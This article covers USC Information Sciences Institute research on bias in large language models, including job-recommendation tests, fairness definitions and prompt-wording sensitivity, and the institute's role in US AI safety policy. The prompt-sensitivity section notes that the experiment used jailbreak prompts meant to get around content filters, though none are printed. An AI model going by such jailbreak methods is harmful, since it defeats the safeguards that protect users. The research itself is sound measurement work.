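# USC Information Sciences Institute research on large language model bias and generative AI risks

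## The institute and what it says about responsible AI

The Information Sciences Institute (ISI) is a research institute in the University of Southern California's (USC) Viterbi School of Engineering. Its headquarters are in Marina del Rey, in Los Angeles County, and it has smaller offices near Washington and Boston. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, several ISI researchers have studied the risks of large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which lets them answer questions and write. LLMs are a kind of generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video. The researchers wanted to know whether the models treat groups of people differently, how much an answer depends on the wording of the request, and how propagandists could use the technology.

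Keith Uncapher founded ISI in 1972 with funding from ARPA, the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA. Its early work was on computer networks. In the 1980s, Paul Mockapetris invented the Domain Name System there, which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. ISI has since expanded into chips, satellites, quantum computing and AI. It also belongs to the USC School of Advanced Computing, a newer unit within the engineering school. The university has since renamed that unit after Mark and Mary Stevens, who gave $200 million for AI and computing, as USC Today reported in *Mark and Mary Stevens give $200 million to power AI research* (2026).

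In the USC Information Sciences Institute's *2024 Year in Review* (2024), associate director Terry Benzel calls ISI a "soft money" institute, meaning that it must keep winning outside grants and contracts to pay for its work. It spent $80 million on research that year and won 45 new awards from the federal government, industry and philanthropists. Defense, intelligence and health agencies are its most important funders. Executive director Craig Knoblock said that "so much of our research funding" comes from DARPA and its sister agencies, according to Cohen (2023), in *Adam Russell to Lead USC Information Sciences Institute’s Artificial Intelligence Division*. The 2024 awards include a DARPA project to build an AI adviser for players of the board game Diplomacy and a set of checking tools for Bible translators, so research on the harms of AI is just one part of ISI's work. Some ISI researchers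 test the products of the AI industry, which is also a potential source of funding. Benzel writes that ISI is seeking money from foundations and companies because private spending on AI now rivals that of the government agencies.

Four people did most of the work covered here. Emilio Ferrara leads a research team at ISI and is also a professor in USC's computer science department and its Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism. His essays on bias and the misuse of generative AI are his own arguments, not institute policy. Fred Morstatter, a research associate professor, supervised the doctoral student Abel Salinas. They tested how ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA models recommend jobs to different people, and later how small changes to a request alter the answer. Luca Luceri, a research assistant professor, studies online manipulation and worked on a simulation of influence campaigns run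 by AI. In *Making AI safe and fair*, an article for ISI's news pages, Lee distinguishes Salinas and Morstatter's measurement of bias from Ferrara's exploration of risks "through a conceptual lens".

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, who had both studied at ISI, co-wrote the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need". It introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and nearly every LLM since.

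An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training it receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software compares this guess with the token that really follows, then nudges the model's parameters (billions of adjustable numbers) so that the true token would get a little more probability next time. Over the whole body of text, training pushes down the quantity

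$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability the model gave it after seeing everything before it.

The simplest way for an LLM to acquire a stereotype, though not the only one, is to learn it from patterns in the training text. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does in that text, a model that predicts well has to reproduce the difference. Nobody writes rules about grammar or nurses into the model, and the formula has no term for fairness.

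The software usually writes an answer by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. The same request can therefore produce different answers, so a single striking reply proves little, and experimenters send the same question many times.

A model fresh from this training continues text and does nothing else. Give it a question and it may well produce five more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In the version that uses human feedback, people first write model answers for the LLM to imitate. Then they look at pairs of answers, A and B, and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these choices, commonly through

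$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and a final round of training adjusts the LLM toward answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

This training mostly changes the model's manner, teaching it to follow instructions, keep a polite tone, and decline some requests. It also brings in the raters' tastes and the guidelines their employer gave them. It does not erase what the model learned earlier. An LLM can refuse to endorse a stereotype when asked about it directly and still act on it in a task that no rater thought to check, such as suggesting jobs for a user's friend.

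The text a user gives the model is the prompt. Developers often put standing instructions before it that the user never sees. Every probability in the answer depends on the entire sequence, including the text around the question and details as small as a stray space or a "thank you" at the end. Researchers have to measure whether such details shift the probabilities enough to change the answer.

### Russell and "H > AI"

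Most of ISI's public statements about responsible AI since 2023 have come from Adam Russell, who took over its AI Division on July 10 of that year. The division then had more than 170 faculty, staff and graduate students. Russell is a social anthropologist who had spent a decade managing research programs at DARPA and at IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. In that role he had funded the division.

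When he arrived, he told Cohen that AI has hard problems, topical problems, and "then there are the really important problems". He wanted the division to work on the important ones but didn't specify them, saying he hoped to help his colleagues work out which they were. He described himself as an "apocaloptimist", someone who sees enormous opportunities and enormous risks at once, and asked the division to stay "technically excellent, but also technically truthful".

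The slogan "H > AI", with H for humans, came out of Adam Russell's time as director. On its profile page *Adam Russell*, the USC Information Sciences Institute gives it three meanings: people and their world should be greater than AI, greater because of AI, and greater with AI. These are quite different ambitions. One could come close to testing "greater with" by giving the same task to people, to a machine, and to the two together. "Greater because of" is a causal claim, and checking it would require a comparison with places or institutions that did without the technology. "Greater than" is the least clear. If it means that people outperform machines, it is already false for many tasks. The division's plan for 2025, in the institute's annual review, suggests a softer reading in which human judgment and wellbeing come first and AI remains a tool. The plan also acknowledges the "no small irony"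 that people may need better AI to stay ahead of it.

The plan divides the research into AI Now (using present systems in medicine, science and decision-making), AI Next (developing new techniques, including ways to make AI act in line with shared values) and AI in the Wild (studying how AI affects people once it is in use). The tests of bias and the work on manipulation fit best under AI in the Wild.

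Russell had used that phrase in November 2023, after the first AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park in England. He sat on panels there about losing control of AI and about what scientists could do. In an interview with McQuiston (2023), in *Beyond ChatGPT*, he said that companies build and release AI "at the speed of engineering" while the study of its risks moves at the much slower speed of science. He also called the choice between present harms and future dangers false, because a proper science of AI safety should handle both.

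He saw two jobs for universities. The first was to do basic research that companies might neglect in the commercial rush. He thought it was needed because the design behind generative AI was limited, though the case for basic research doesn't depend on that 2023 judgment. The second was to turn AI safety into what he called a "mature science", with shared infrastructure, standard methods, and studies that confirm or overturn earlier ones. He compared the field to early chemistry, when people threw substances together to see what happened, and said it had no periodic table yet.

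That second point is consistent with ISI's own research. If a bias score changes when someone rewords the prompt, the field lacks an agreed way to measure bias, which is the kind of immaturity Russell meant. His conclusion about policy is less well supported. Lee reports that Russell saw two camps at the summit, one wanting to slow AI engineering down and one wanting to speed up the science of safety, and that he sided with the second because slowing down was "probably impossible". His argument depends heavily on that assumption, because if a slowdown were possible, nobody would have to choose between the camps. Russell also had a stake in the role of universities, as he was then thinking about what a research center for the science of AI safety might look like.

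He also interviewed his colleagues on his podcast *AI/nsiders*, which began in 2023. A successor, *ISI/nsiders*, expanded to the rest of the institute in November 2024. The institute titles each episode with a remark from the guest, and some of these remarks concern responsibility and misuse. Morstatter's, in the USC Information Sciences Institute's *Research News Feed*, is "We answer questions that companies are not brave enough to answer". Luceri's, as the institute lists it, is about the need to settle who is responsible when AI makes a mistake. The title Moothedath gives for the research engineer Jacob Lichtefeld's episode, *Researchers have to ask themselves how AI can be used*, is about how others could use AI for "nefarious purposes". The conversations are mainly about the guests themselves, and Lichtefeld's also covers his background in dance. They show that the subject comes up at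 ISI, but not that the institute has a procedure for reviewing research before publication.

### The US AI Safety Institute

Soon after Russell expressed his wish for a science of AI safety, the US government set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), along with a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations. USC Viterbi (2024) announced in February 2024 that USC had joined the consortium as a founding member, one of about 30 universities. Yolanda Gil, a principal scientist at ISI, led USC's participation.

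On April 16, 2024, Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo appointed Russell chief vision officer of the safety institute, according to NIST's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The same announcement named Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on AI alignment, head of AI safety. Russell remained director of ISI's AI Division while on loan to the safety institute under an arrangement that lets federal agencies borrow university staff. According to NIST's profile page *Adam Russell*, his task was to shape the safety institute's vision and strategy and explain them to the outside world.

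On June 3, 2025, Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The center stayed within NIST, which described the center's new role as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025). Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) that the center's evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", by which Lutnick meant cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. His examples do not include discrimination by chatbots, the subject of much of ISI's work.

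The center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, stepped in as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). ABC News found in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that by November 2026 the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. Russell had wanted common methods and open, confirmatory studies from a mature science, and a center that doesn't publish can contribute little to either.

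Russell had left his post there by October 2025, when he appeared on a panel in Los Angeles as ISI's division director and a former chief vision officer. Gruet writes in *AI’s Promise and Peril* that Russell still wanted AI safety to be "a science rather than faith". He has since gone on loan again, this time to the National Science Foundation, to lead X-Labs, a program through which the NSF aims to invest up to $1.5 billion over ten years.

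### A new director, and what an outsider could check

Jonathan May now directs the AI Division, according to the USC Information Sciences Institute's 2026 *Leadership* page. The institute's profile *Jonathan May* describes his work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, including research on chatbots meant to curb online abuse. At the October 2025 panel, which Russell also attended, May warned against treating AI systems as if they were people ("At the end of the day it's a big matrix") and called AI "yet another rich get richer technology". He was giving his opinions as a researcher, while Russell was still in charge.

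The division's stated aims did not change when May replaced Russell as director. The USC Information Sciences Institute updated the director's name on the division's overview page and left everything else the same, including the figures of 57 research projects and 86 PhD students. The page still lists AI fairness as a research area. It does not include the slogan "H > AI", but it didn't under Russell either, so the omission doesn't show that May has dropped it. The slogan still appears in Russell's profile as "our vision", though it is hard to say whether anyone else still shares it.

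The division's plan for 2025 mentions standards and evaluations for testing AI before release and monitoring it afterward, but it names no system, date or measure, so the division could not fail to live up to it. If the division promised to run the same bias test on every major new chatbot and publish the results each year, anyone could check whether it had done so. The closest things to such a promise in ISI's annual review are in the lists of funded projects, where it will eventually be clear whether the methods have been developed. May and the law professor Jonathan Choi undertook to develop techniques for detecting bias in legal texts, and another team is building automated tests of medical chatbots for a federal health agency.

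ISI's news articles, including Lee's and Gruet's, end with a notice that the text "may feature some AI-assisted content". Readers cannot tell from the notice whether a particular article contains such content, or where.

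## Bias in language models: Ferrara's essay and a test with job recommendations

Before ChatGPT appeared, Gruet (2022), in *That's Just Common Sense*, announced an ISI finding that up to 38.6% of the "facts" in common-sense databases used by AI were biased. The figure comes from *Lawyers are Dishonest?* by Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), who used a program to label sentences on social groups as positive, negative or neutral. The program labeled 38.6% of about 30,000 such sentences in one database, GenericsKB, as positive or negative, compared with 3.4% in the better-known ConceptNet. Its labels matched those of human labelers on only 60.9% of the GenericsKB sentences they checked, so 38.6% is a rough estimate of the share of slanted sentences, including flattering ones.

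Bias is harder to find in an LLM than in such a database, because an LLM stores what it has learned in billions of parameters rather than in sentences that anyone can read and delete. Emilio Ferrara posted an essay on the problem, *Should ChatGPT be Biased?*, in April 2023, and the journal First Monday published it that November. Ferrara (2023) defines bias as systematic misrepresentation, misattribution or factual distortion that leads a model to favor some groups or ideas, perpetuate stereotypes, or make wrong assumptions from the patterns it has learned.

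This definition combines factual error with value judgment. If a model overstates the share of nurses who are women, anyone can look up the right number. Most nurses are women, but whether the model should therefore write "she" for a nurse of unknown sex depends on what people want from it.

Ferrara lists five points at which bias can enter a model. The training data may already contain it, or developers may introduce it by their choice of texts. The learning algorithm can make it worse by giving too much weight to some features of the data. The people who label examples bring their own judgments, including in fine-tuning with human feedback. Product design can add bias when a company builds for one kind of customer and neglects others. The fifth source is policy, meaning the developer's decisions about what the model may do. Ferrara's example is the guardrails on ChatGPT and Microsoft's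 Bing chatbot, which were supposed to prevent toxic output. A rule against one bias can therefore create another, and some later hiring tests are consistent with that.

He also distinguishes six types:

- demographic bias, toward or against groups such as genders and races;
- cultural bias, which repeats stereotypes about cultures;
- linguistic bias, such as better performance in English than in languages with little text online;
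- temporal bias, because the training data cover a limited period;
- confirmation bias, when the training text comes from people who sought out information they already agreed with;
- ideological and political bias.

The list groups different kinds of problems together. A model that has no information about last month's news is out of date, and it is a stretch to put that in the same category as a preference for male engineers.

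### Whether developers can remove bias

Ferrara gives four reasons why some bias will remain. Human language is full of stereotypes that are hard to separate from the useful patterns. Cultures disagree about what is acceptable, so a developer has to decide whose norms to build in. Fairness has several meanings. Language and culture also keep changing, so a model that was acceptable last year may not be now.

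Most of this shows only that the work is difficult and never finished. The point about fairness could be much stronger, because some definitions of fairness contradict each other. Ferrara recommends checking models against three of them (demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds) but doesn't analyze the conflict.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. A perfect selector picks every qualified applicant and nobody else. It satisfies equal opportunity, which requires that qualified people have the same chance of being picked in both groups (here 100%). It also satisfies equalized odds, which adds the same requirement for unqualified people (here 0%). But it fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, because it picks 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

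A cleverer selector would not help. Let $T$ be a qualified applicant's chance of selection and $F$ an unqualified applicant's chance, each the same in both groups, as equalized odds requires. Equal selection rates then mean

$$0.5T + 0.5F = 0.2T + 0.8F$$

which is true only if $T = F$. The selector would have to give unqualified applicants the same chance as qualified ones, which is a lottery.

Ferrara is right that developers must choose a definition of fairness and that someone can reasonably object to any choice. But this is a narrower result than the inevitability of bias, because the arithmetic doesn't make a model repeat slurs or invent facts about a group. The example also leaves the word "qualified" unexamined. If group B has fewer qualified applicants because its schools were worse or because the test of qualification is skewed, a selector that satisfies equal opportunity perpetuates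 that disadvantage, which is one of the better arguments for demographic parity.

Ferrara also argues that a biased model can still be useful if its users know its limitations and allow for them. In some limited cases, he thinks, a model's bias may even match the setting in which people use it and reveal real inequalities. A sociologist who studies sexism in job advertisements, for example, might want a model that has absorbed it. But this second claim fits badly with his definition of bias, because a bias that represents the world correctly is not a misrepresentation. Ordinary users would also find it hard to allow for a model's limitations, since someone who asks a chatbot for job ideas sees one answer and cannot tell what it would have suggested to somebody else.

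Ferrara's remedies include regular audits, retraining on more balanced data, fairness measures, algorithms that reweight the data, more diverse development teams, and people who review a model's answers and can override them. He concedes that filters miss things in so much text and that reviewers have biases of their own. Mehrabi and colleagues had already tried one of these remedies when they filtered the slanted statements out of ConceptNet and retrained a model on the rest. Its output became less biased, but human judges rated the quality lower.

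Ferrara's answer to his title question amounts to a qualified no. He argues that developers should keep reducing bias, though they will not eliminate it, and that in the meantime a biased model may be acceptable for limited uses under expert supervision. He reports no data of his own, so the essay does not establish how biased ChatGPT was in 2023 or which of the five entry points mattered most.

### Small biases and large effects

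Ferrara also claims in the essay that a small bias may do great harm while a large one may do little. He developed the idea in July 2023 in *The Butterfly Effect in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrara, 2023), which borrows the butterfly effect from chaos theory. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz noticed that tiny changes to the starting values of a weather model produced completely different long-range forecasts.

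Ferrara's most convincing mechanism is feedback. If police records overstate crime in one neighborhood, software that learns from them sends more officers there. The officers make more arrests, and the new records make the neighborhood look even worse.

His real-world examples are weaker evidence. He takes them from other people's work: face recognition software that made more errors on women and on people with darker skin, a health-care algorithm that treated past spending as a measure of medical need and so underrated the needs of Black patients, and a recruiting tool trained on ten years of mostly male résumés. It isn't clear that any of these systems started from a *small* bias, and an archive of mostly male résumés looks like a large one. Demonstrating a butterfly effect would require training the same system twice on slightly different data and measuring how far the results diverge,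 which Ferrara did not do. He also gives no scale for "small" and "large", so his claim is compatible with any outcome.

Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago later ran an experiment that comes closer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had LLMs make 40 hires, one at a time, in an imaginary city. For each job the model chose among four applicants from invented groups with names such as Tufa and Weki, and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. The models were not told that every applicant had a 90% chance of success at every job, so any difference between groups in the early results was luck. The models nevertheless began to reserve types of work for particular groups. The pairings varied from run to run, which suggests that they came from the game and not from the training data.

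The researchers sorted the jobs into four types and measured the segregation as

$$\text{SI} = 2 - \overline{H}$$

where $\overline{H}$ is the average entropy, in bits, of the groups' job assignments. Entropy is 2 if a group's members are spread evenly over the four types and 0 if they all do the same type of work, so SI runs from 0 (even) to 2 (complete segregation). Random hiring scores about 0.25, because 40 hires rarely come out even. Human players scored 0.84 and the leading models 1.39 on average. Those two numbers account for the statement in Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* that LLMs scored 65% higher than humans on job segregation. The article mentions newer models such as GPT-5.4, but the averages in the 2025 paper come from older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

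Within each family, newer and larger models segregated more. The goal probably contributed, because the instructions rewarded only successful hires. All groups were equally good, so a model lost nothing by sticking with whatever had worked first. Adding diversity to the goal was the most reliable remedy.

### Job recommendations for a laid-off friend

In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (Salinas, Shah et al., 2023), Abel Salinas, Fred Morstatter and three colleagues made the kind of measurement that Ferrara's essay lacks. They asked two models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and Meta's LLaMA (65 billion parameters), for job ideas for a friend who had just been laid off. In one of the three templates, the user explained that the friend would have to go back to Mexico if she did not find work, and asked what jobs she should look into while still in the United States. The researchers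 varied the pronoun and the country.

They used "he" and "she" and counted 20 nationalities, made up of 19 foreign countries and an American baseline that named no country. They had asked ChatGPT for a list of common nationalities, and its list contained no African country. Three templates, two pronouns and 20 nationalities made 120 requests, which also asked for the average pay of each job. Each model answered each request 50 times, for 6,000 responses per model and 12,000 in total.

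ChatGPT generated 614 different job titles and LLaMA 6,106, among them "Bed Warmer" and "Arabian Princess". To make them comparable, the researchers used software that converts each title into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar titles, and then groups the similar titles together. This gave 17 job types for ChatGPT and 19 for LLaMA. The researchers then counted how often each type turned up for each pronoun and country. Their standard was demographic parity, under which everyone should get roughly the same recommendations. This standard suits the test better than a real hiring decision because the requests included no information about the friend's skills.

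Both models suggested assistant, associate and administrative jobs more often to women, and trades such as electrician, plumber and welder more often to men. With two of the three templates, ChatGPT's chance of suggesting a job from the group that included drivers, warehouse workers and laborers differed by more than 20 percentage points between men and women. LLaMA's largest gap for any job type was under 10 points.

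The results for Mexicans were more extreme. With two of the templates, ChatGPT suggested work in software and engineering in over 90% of its responses for every other nationality. For Mexicans it did so in under 15%, whichever template the researchers used. The median salaries of the suggested jobs show the same gap:

| Country in the request | ChatGPT, men | ChatGPT, women | LLaMA, men | LLaMA, women |
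|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | $30,000 | $29,000 | $45,000 | $43,000 |
| None (baseline) | $33,000 | $45,000 | $59,000 | $56,000 |
| Brazil | $87,000 | $89,000 | $69,000 | $55,000 |
| India | $88,000 | $93,000 | $80,000 | $77,000 |
| Switzerland | $106,000 | $105,000 | $67,000 | $53,000 |

Salinas and colleagues expected the baseline, a friend of no stated nationality, to be offered roughly the average salary for the other countries, but ChatGPT's baseline salaries were nearly as low as those for a Mexican friend. The results therefore don't simply show ChatGPT starting from a normal salary and lowering it for Mexicans. Perhaps ChatGPT assumed that anyone who must leave the country without a job was a skilled worker on a visa, except when the person was Mexican. The researchers did not test this explanation, and such an assumption would still be a stereotype. The comparison between Mexico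 and the other 18 countries is sound, because only the country's name changed. The researchers suspect that the models picked up hostile portrayals of Mexicans from the news and social media, but they did not examine the training data.

They also compared the recommendations with US labor statistics for 2021. ChatGPT often recommended a job more to men if men were overrepresented in it, and LLaMA did too, with some exceptions. But both models understated the real pay gap between men and women, and ChatGPT's pay estimates for the two were almost equal.

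The study is limited to two genders, a list of countries that ChatGPT chose, and one kind of request. The results also depended on how the request was worded. The chance that ChatGPT would suggest a given job type had an average standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points across the three templates, although they all asked for the same thing. Salinas and Morstatter later studied the effect of wording directly. The researchers doubt that a direct comparison of the two models is fair, because LLaMA's suggestions were so scattered. No real job seekers took part, so the study doesn't show whether such advice would have changed what they applied for.

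### What newer models do

These results come from two models from early 2023, which developers have since replaced many times. The closest follow-up, *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025), reused the prompt about a laid-off friend in English, Spanish and German, with 25 countries and four sets of pronouns. The researchers sent 300,000 requests to five Llama-family models. The versions fine-tuned to follow instructions were the least biased, and Llama 3 Instruct spread its suggestions quite evenly over countries. Some models that looked balanced on gender or on country alone still suggested low-status jobs for women from particular countries. The researchers did not test ChatGPT, so their results don't show whether its treatment of Mexicans has changed.

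Other researchers have tested hiring decisions and often found the bias reversed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applications identical except for the name and asked whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model Salinas had used, favored typically White names over typically Black ones by 2.12 percentage points and men over women by 1.92. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or the opposite one, up to 3.01 points in favor of Black names and 5.80 in favor of women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender. Gao and colleagues think changes in fine-tuning explain the reversal, which is plausible, but their evidence for the old pattern comes from only one 2023 model.

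Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, also found that models favored women. He had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for promotions, loans and other benefits, and swapped the genders so that each set of documents appeared under both. The models chose the woman in 56.4% of cases. Salinas and colleagues had advised developers to leave demographic details out of prompts where possible. Rozado's results show that this is hard, since removing the gender field but keeping the first names lowered the share only to 54.1%. The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their gender, with the models picking whoever came first 57.2% of the time.

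The older bias persists in some models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers six models that anyone can download, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The models gave lower scores to women when the job posting used "agentic" language (words about drive and assertiveness), and to non-White candidates when it contained coded hints of exclusion. Stanford University (2025) reported that ChatGPT made imaginary women younger and less experienced when it wrote their résumés. It then rated older men highest, even when the résumés had started from the same information.

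Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models from about 2023, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, how qualified a candidate was, whether they would hire the candidate, and what they would pay. The models were more likely to hire women and generally rated them as more qualified, but most offered women less money. The overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. Telling the models to be fair did not reliably reduce the bias.

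The split between hiring and pay persists in newer models. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models what salary a job candidate should aim for. Their 80,000 requests varied the candidate's name and pronouns but not the qualifications, and didn't mention anyone's family or preferences. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, with gaps from $1,594 (Llama 3.3) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men.

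Gao and colleagues also audited three of those models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, and found that they either treated men and women alike or favored women. An employer could truthfully report that GPT-5.4-mini had passed a test for gender bias in hiring while the model was advising women to ask for less.

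## How small changes to a prompt alter the answer

In the job recommendation test, three templates that asked for the same thing produced noticeably different results. Salinas and Morstatter (2024) studied this problem separately in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*. They put the same questions to ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 in many slightly different forms and counted how often the answers changed. They posted the paper in January 2024 and published it that August in Findings of ACL, a proceedings series for language processing research. Ferrara's similarly titled paper covers a different subject, small biases that grow.

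Salinas and Morstatter were mainly worried about data labeling. A social scientist who wants to know whether online abuse rose after an election cannot read a million posts, so an LLM labels each one "toxic" or "non-toxic". If the labels depend on the prompt's wording, a second scientist who phrases the request slightly differently could reach a different conclusion from the same posts. In *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question*, Salinas told Cohen (2024) that researchers were already relying on such labels while "wondering in the back of our heads" how the wording affected them.

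### The experiment

The test had 11,000 questions from 11 tasks. In most tasks, the model had to choose a label, for example whether a comment was toxic, a tweet was sarcastic or a sentence was grammatical. The test also included multiple-choice reading questions and a set of math word problems, the only task without a fixed list of answers. The models were ChatGPT (a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) and Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 so that the models would pick the most probable token at each step.

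The paper gives the number of prompt variants as 24 but lists 23. Seven concern the output format: no particular format, a Python list, CSV, XML, YAML, JSON, and JSON enforced by a setting in OpenAI's interface. Seven are small changes, such as an extra space, "Howdy!" at the start, "Thank you" at the end, or a command in place of a question. Five mention a tip, from "I won't tip by the way" to a promise of $1,000. The last four are jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's content filters. People sometimes use jailbreaks when they label hate speech. The researchers compared the formats with the prompt that specified none, and all other variants with the Python list prompt.

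### Changed answers and changed accuracy

Asking for a particular format changed at least 10% of the answers. Smaller edits changed fewer, but adding a single space at the beginning or end of the prompt still changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers. (Llama's software strips such spaces.) Salinas and Morstatter reported in the first version of the paper that turning the question into a command changed more than 900.

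Some of these answers might have changed even if the prompt had not. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) summarizes research finding that commercial models can answer the same request differently even at settings that should prevent this. Salinas and Morstatter do not report a control in which they sent ChatGPT the same prompt twice.

Accuracy moved much less, at least for ChatGPT:

| Prompt variant | ChatGPT | Llama 70B | Llama 13B | Llama 7B |
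|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python list (baseline) | 78.6% | 65.0% | 57.7% | 41.8% |
| No format specified | 79.6% | 65.2% | 53.7% | 42.2% |
| JSON | 78.5% | 68.8% | 56.4% | 46.1% |
| XML | 74.4% | 56.2% | 54.7% | 43.7% |
| "Howdy!" at the start | 78.0% | 62.6% | 54.6% | 39.7% |
| Command instead of question | 78.3% | 64.3% | 54.4% | 49.4% |
| No tip | 78.0% | 63.1% | 55.2% | 35.3% |
| $1,000 tip | 78.1% | 56.9% | 52.0% | 47.8% |
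| Majority vote over formats | 79.9% | 69.3% | 59.5% | 48.5% |

An invented example shows how answers can change while accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and a greeting turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right. Accuracy stays the same although 100 answers changed. In general, if $a$ answers out of $N$ go from right to wrong, $b$ from wrong to right, and $c$ from one wrong answer to another, then

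$$\text{answers changed} = a + b + c, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = \frac{b - a}{N}$$

Adding a space at the end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's answers but lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, a net loss of about 22 right answers.

If a prompt change alters individual labels but not overall accuracy, someone who only wants to grade the model can ignore it, but someone using the labels to compare two groups can't. If 50 harmless posts by one group are newly mislabeled as toxic, and 50 harmless posts by another group are no longer mislabeled that way, the comparison between the groups changes even though accuracy stays the same.

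Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how labeling errors affect research conclusions. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 models, collected 13 million labels, and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in this risk, so careful phrasing would not have removed it. But a dishonest researcher who picked among the models and a handful of paraphrases could produce a "significant" result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed.

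No output format was best for every task. CSV cut ChatGPT's accuracy on true-or-false reading questions from 78% to 39% but gave its best score on film reviews. Turning on OpenAI's JSON setting, with the prompt unchanged, lowered ChatGPT's overall accuracy from 78.5% to 73.2%. Nearly all of that loss came from the math problems, where accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The math prompt included an instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer, and the setting may have prevented the model from doing so. Jailbreaks usually lowered accuracy, in some cases far more than any other change.

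The larger Llama models changed their answers less often than the smaller ones. Salinas and Morstatter suspect that small models rely more on accidental patterns in the text. One exception to the trend is that Llama 70B's accuracy fell by about eight points when the prompt promised a $1,000 tip. Cohen's article for ISI reports that tipping made little difference, but this is true only of ChatGPT.

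The researchers also took the most common answer across the output formats, and this vote beat each individual format in all four models. ChatGPT gained just 0.3 points over its best format, but users rarely know in advance which format is best. The seven formats averaged about 76.3%, so the vote beat a randomly chosen format by more than three points on average, though it requires several requests for every answer. Voting across the small changes, such as greetings and spaces, gained ChatGPT only 0.1 points over the baseline.

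### Why the answers change

Salinas and Morstatter suspected that the unstable questions were the confusing ones. To test this they used the toxicity task, for which they had chosen comments that at least 100 people had labeled. They measured human disagreement by entropy. If a share $p$ of the people call a comment toxic, its entropy is

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. The researchers computed the same quantity for the model's answers across the prompt variants and looked for a correlation.

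Across all variants, the correlation between human disagreement on a comment and changes in the model's answer was negative for every model, from −0.15 for Llama 70B to −0.37 for Llama 7B. Answers were therefore more likely to change on comments that people agreed on, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Jailbreaks had the strongest negative correlations. For the small changes alone, ChatGPT and Llama 70B showed the expected positive correlation, but at 0.12 and 0.15 it would account for only about 2% of the variation. The paper's verdict on the hypothesis is "Not really!" Baumann and colleagues later found no correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk of wrong conclusions from LLM labels.

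Salinas also guessed, in talking to Cohen, that a greeting might make the model answer more like people on question-and-answer sites such as Quora, where "hello" and "thank you" are common. He did not test this. Two years later, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), a mathematical analysis, reported that the mechanism behind prompt sensitivity was still poorly understood. It also found that prompt templates influenced models' raw token scores more than the questions did.

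His advice was to keep prompts as simple as possible. ChatGPT's results support this weakly, since its best variant had no format request but led by only one point. Llama 70B did better when asked for JSON, so the advice is a reasonable starting point and not a rule.

### Newer models and the scoring problem

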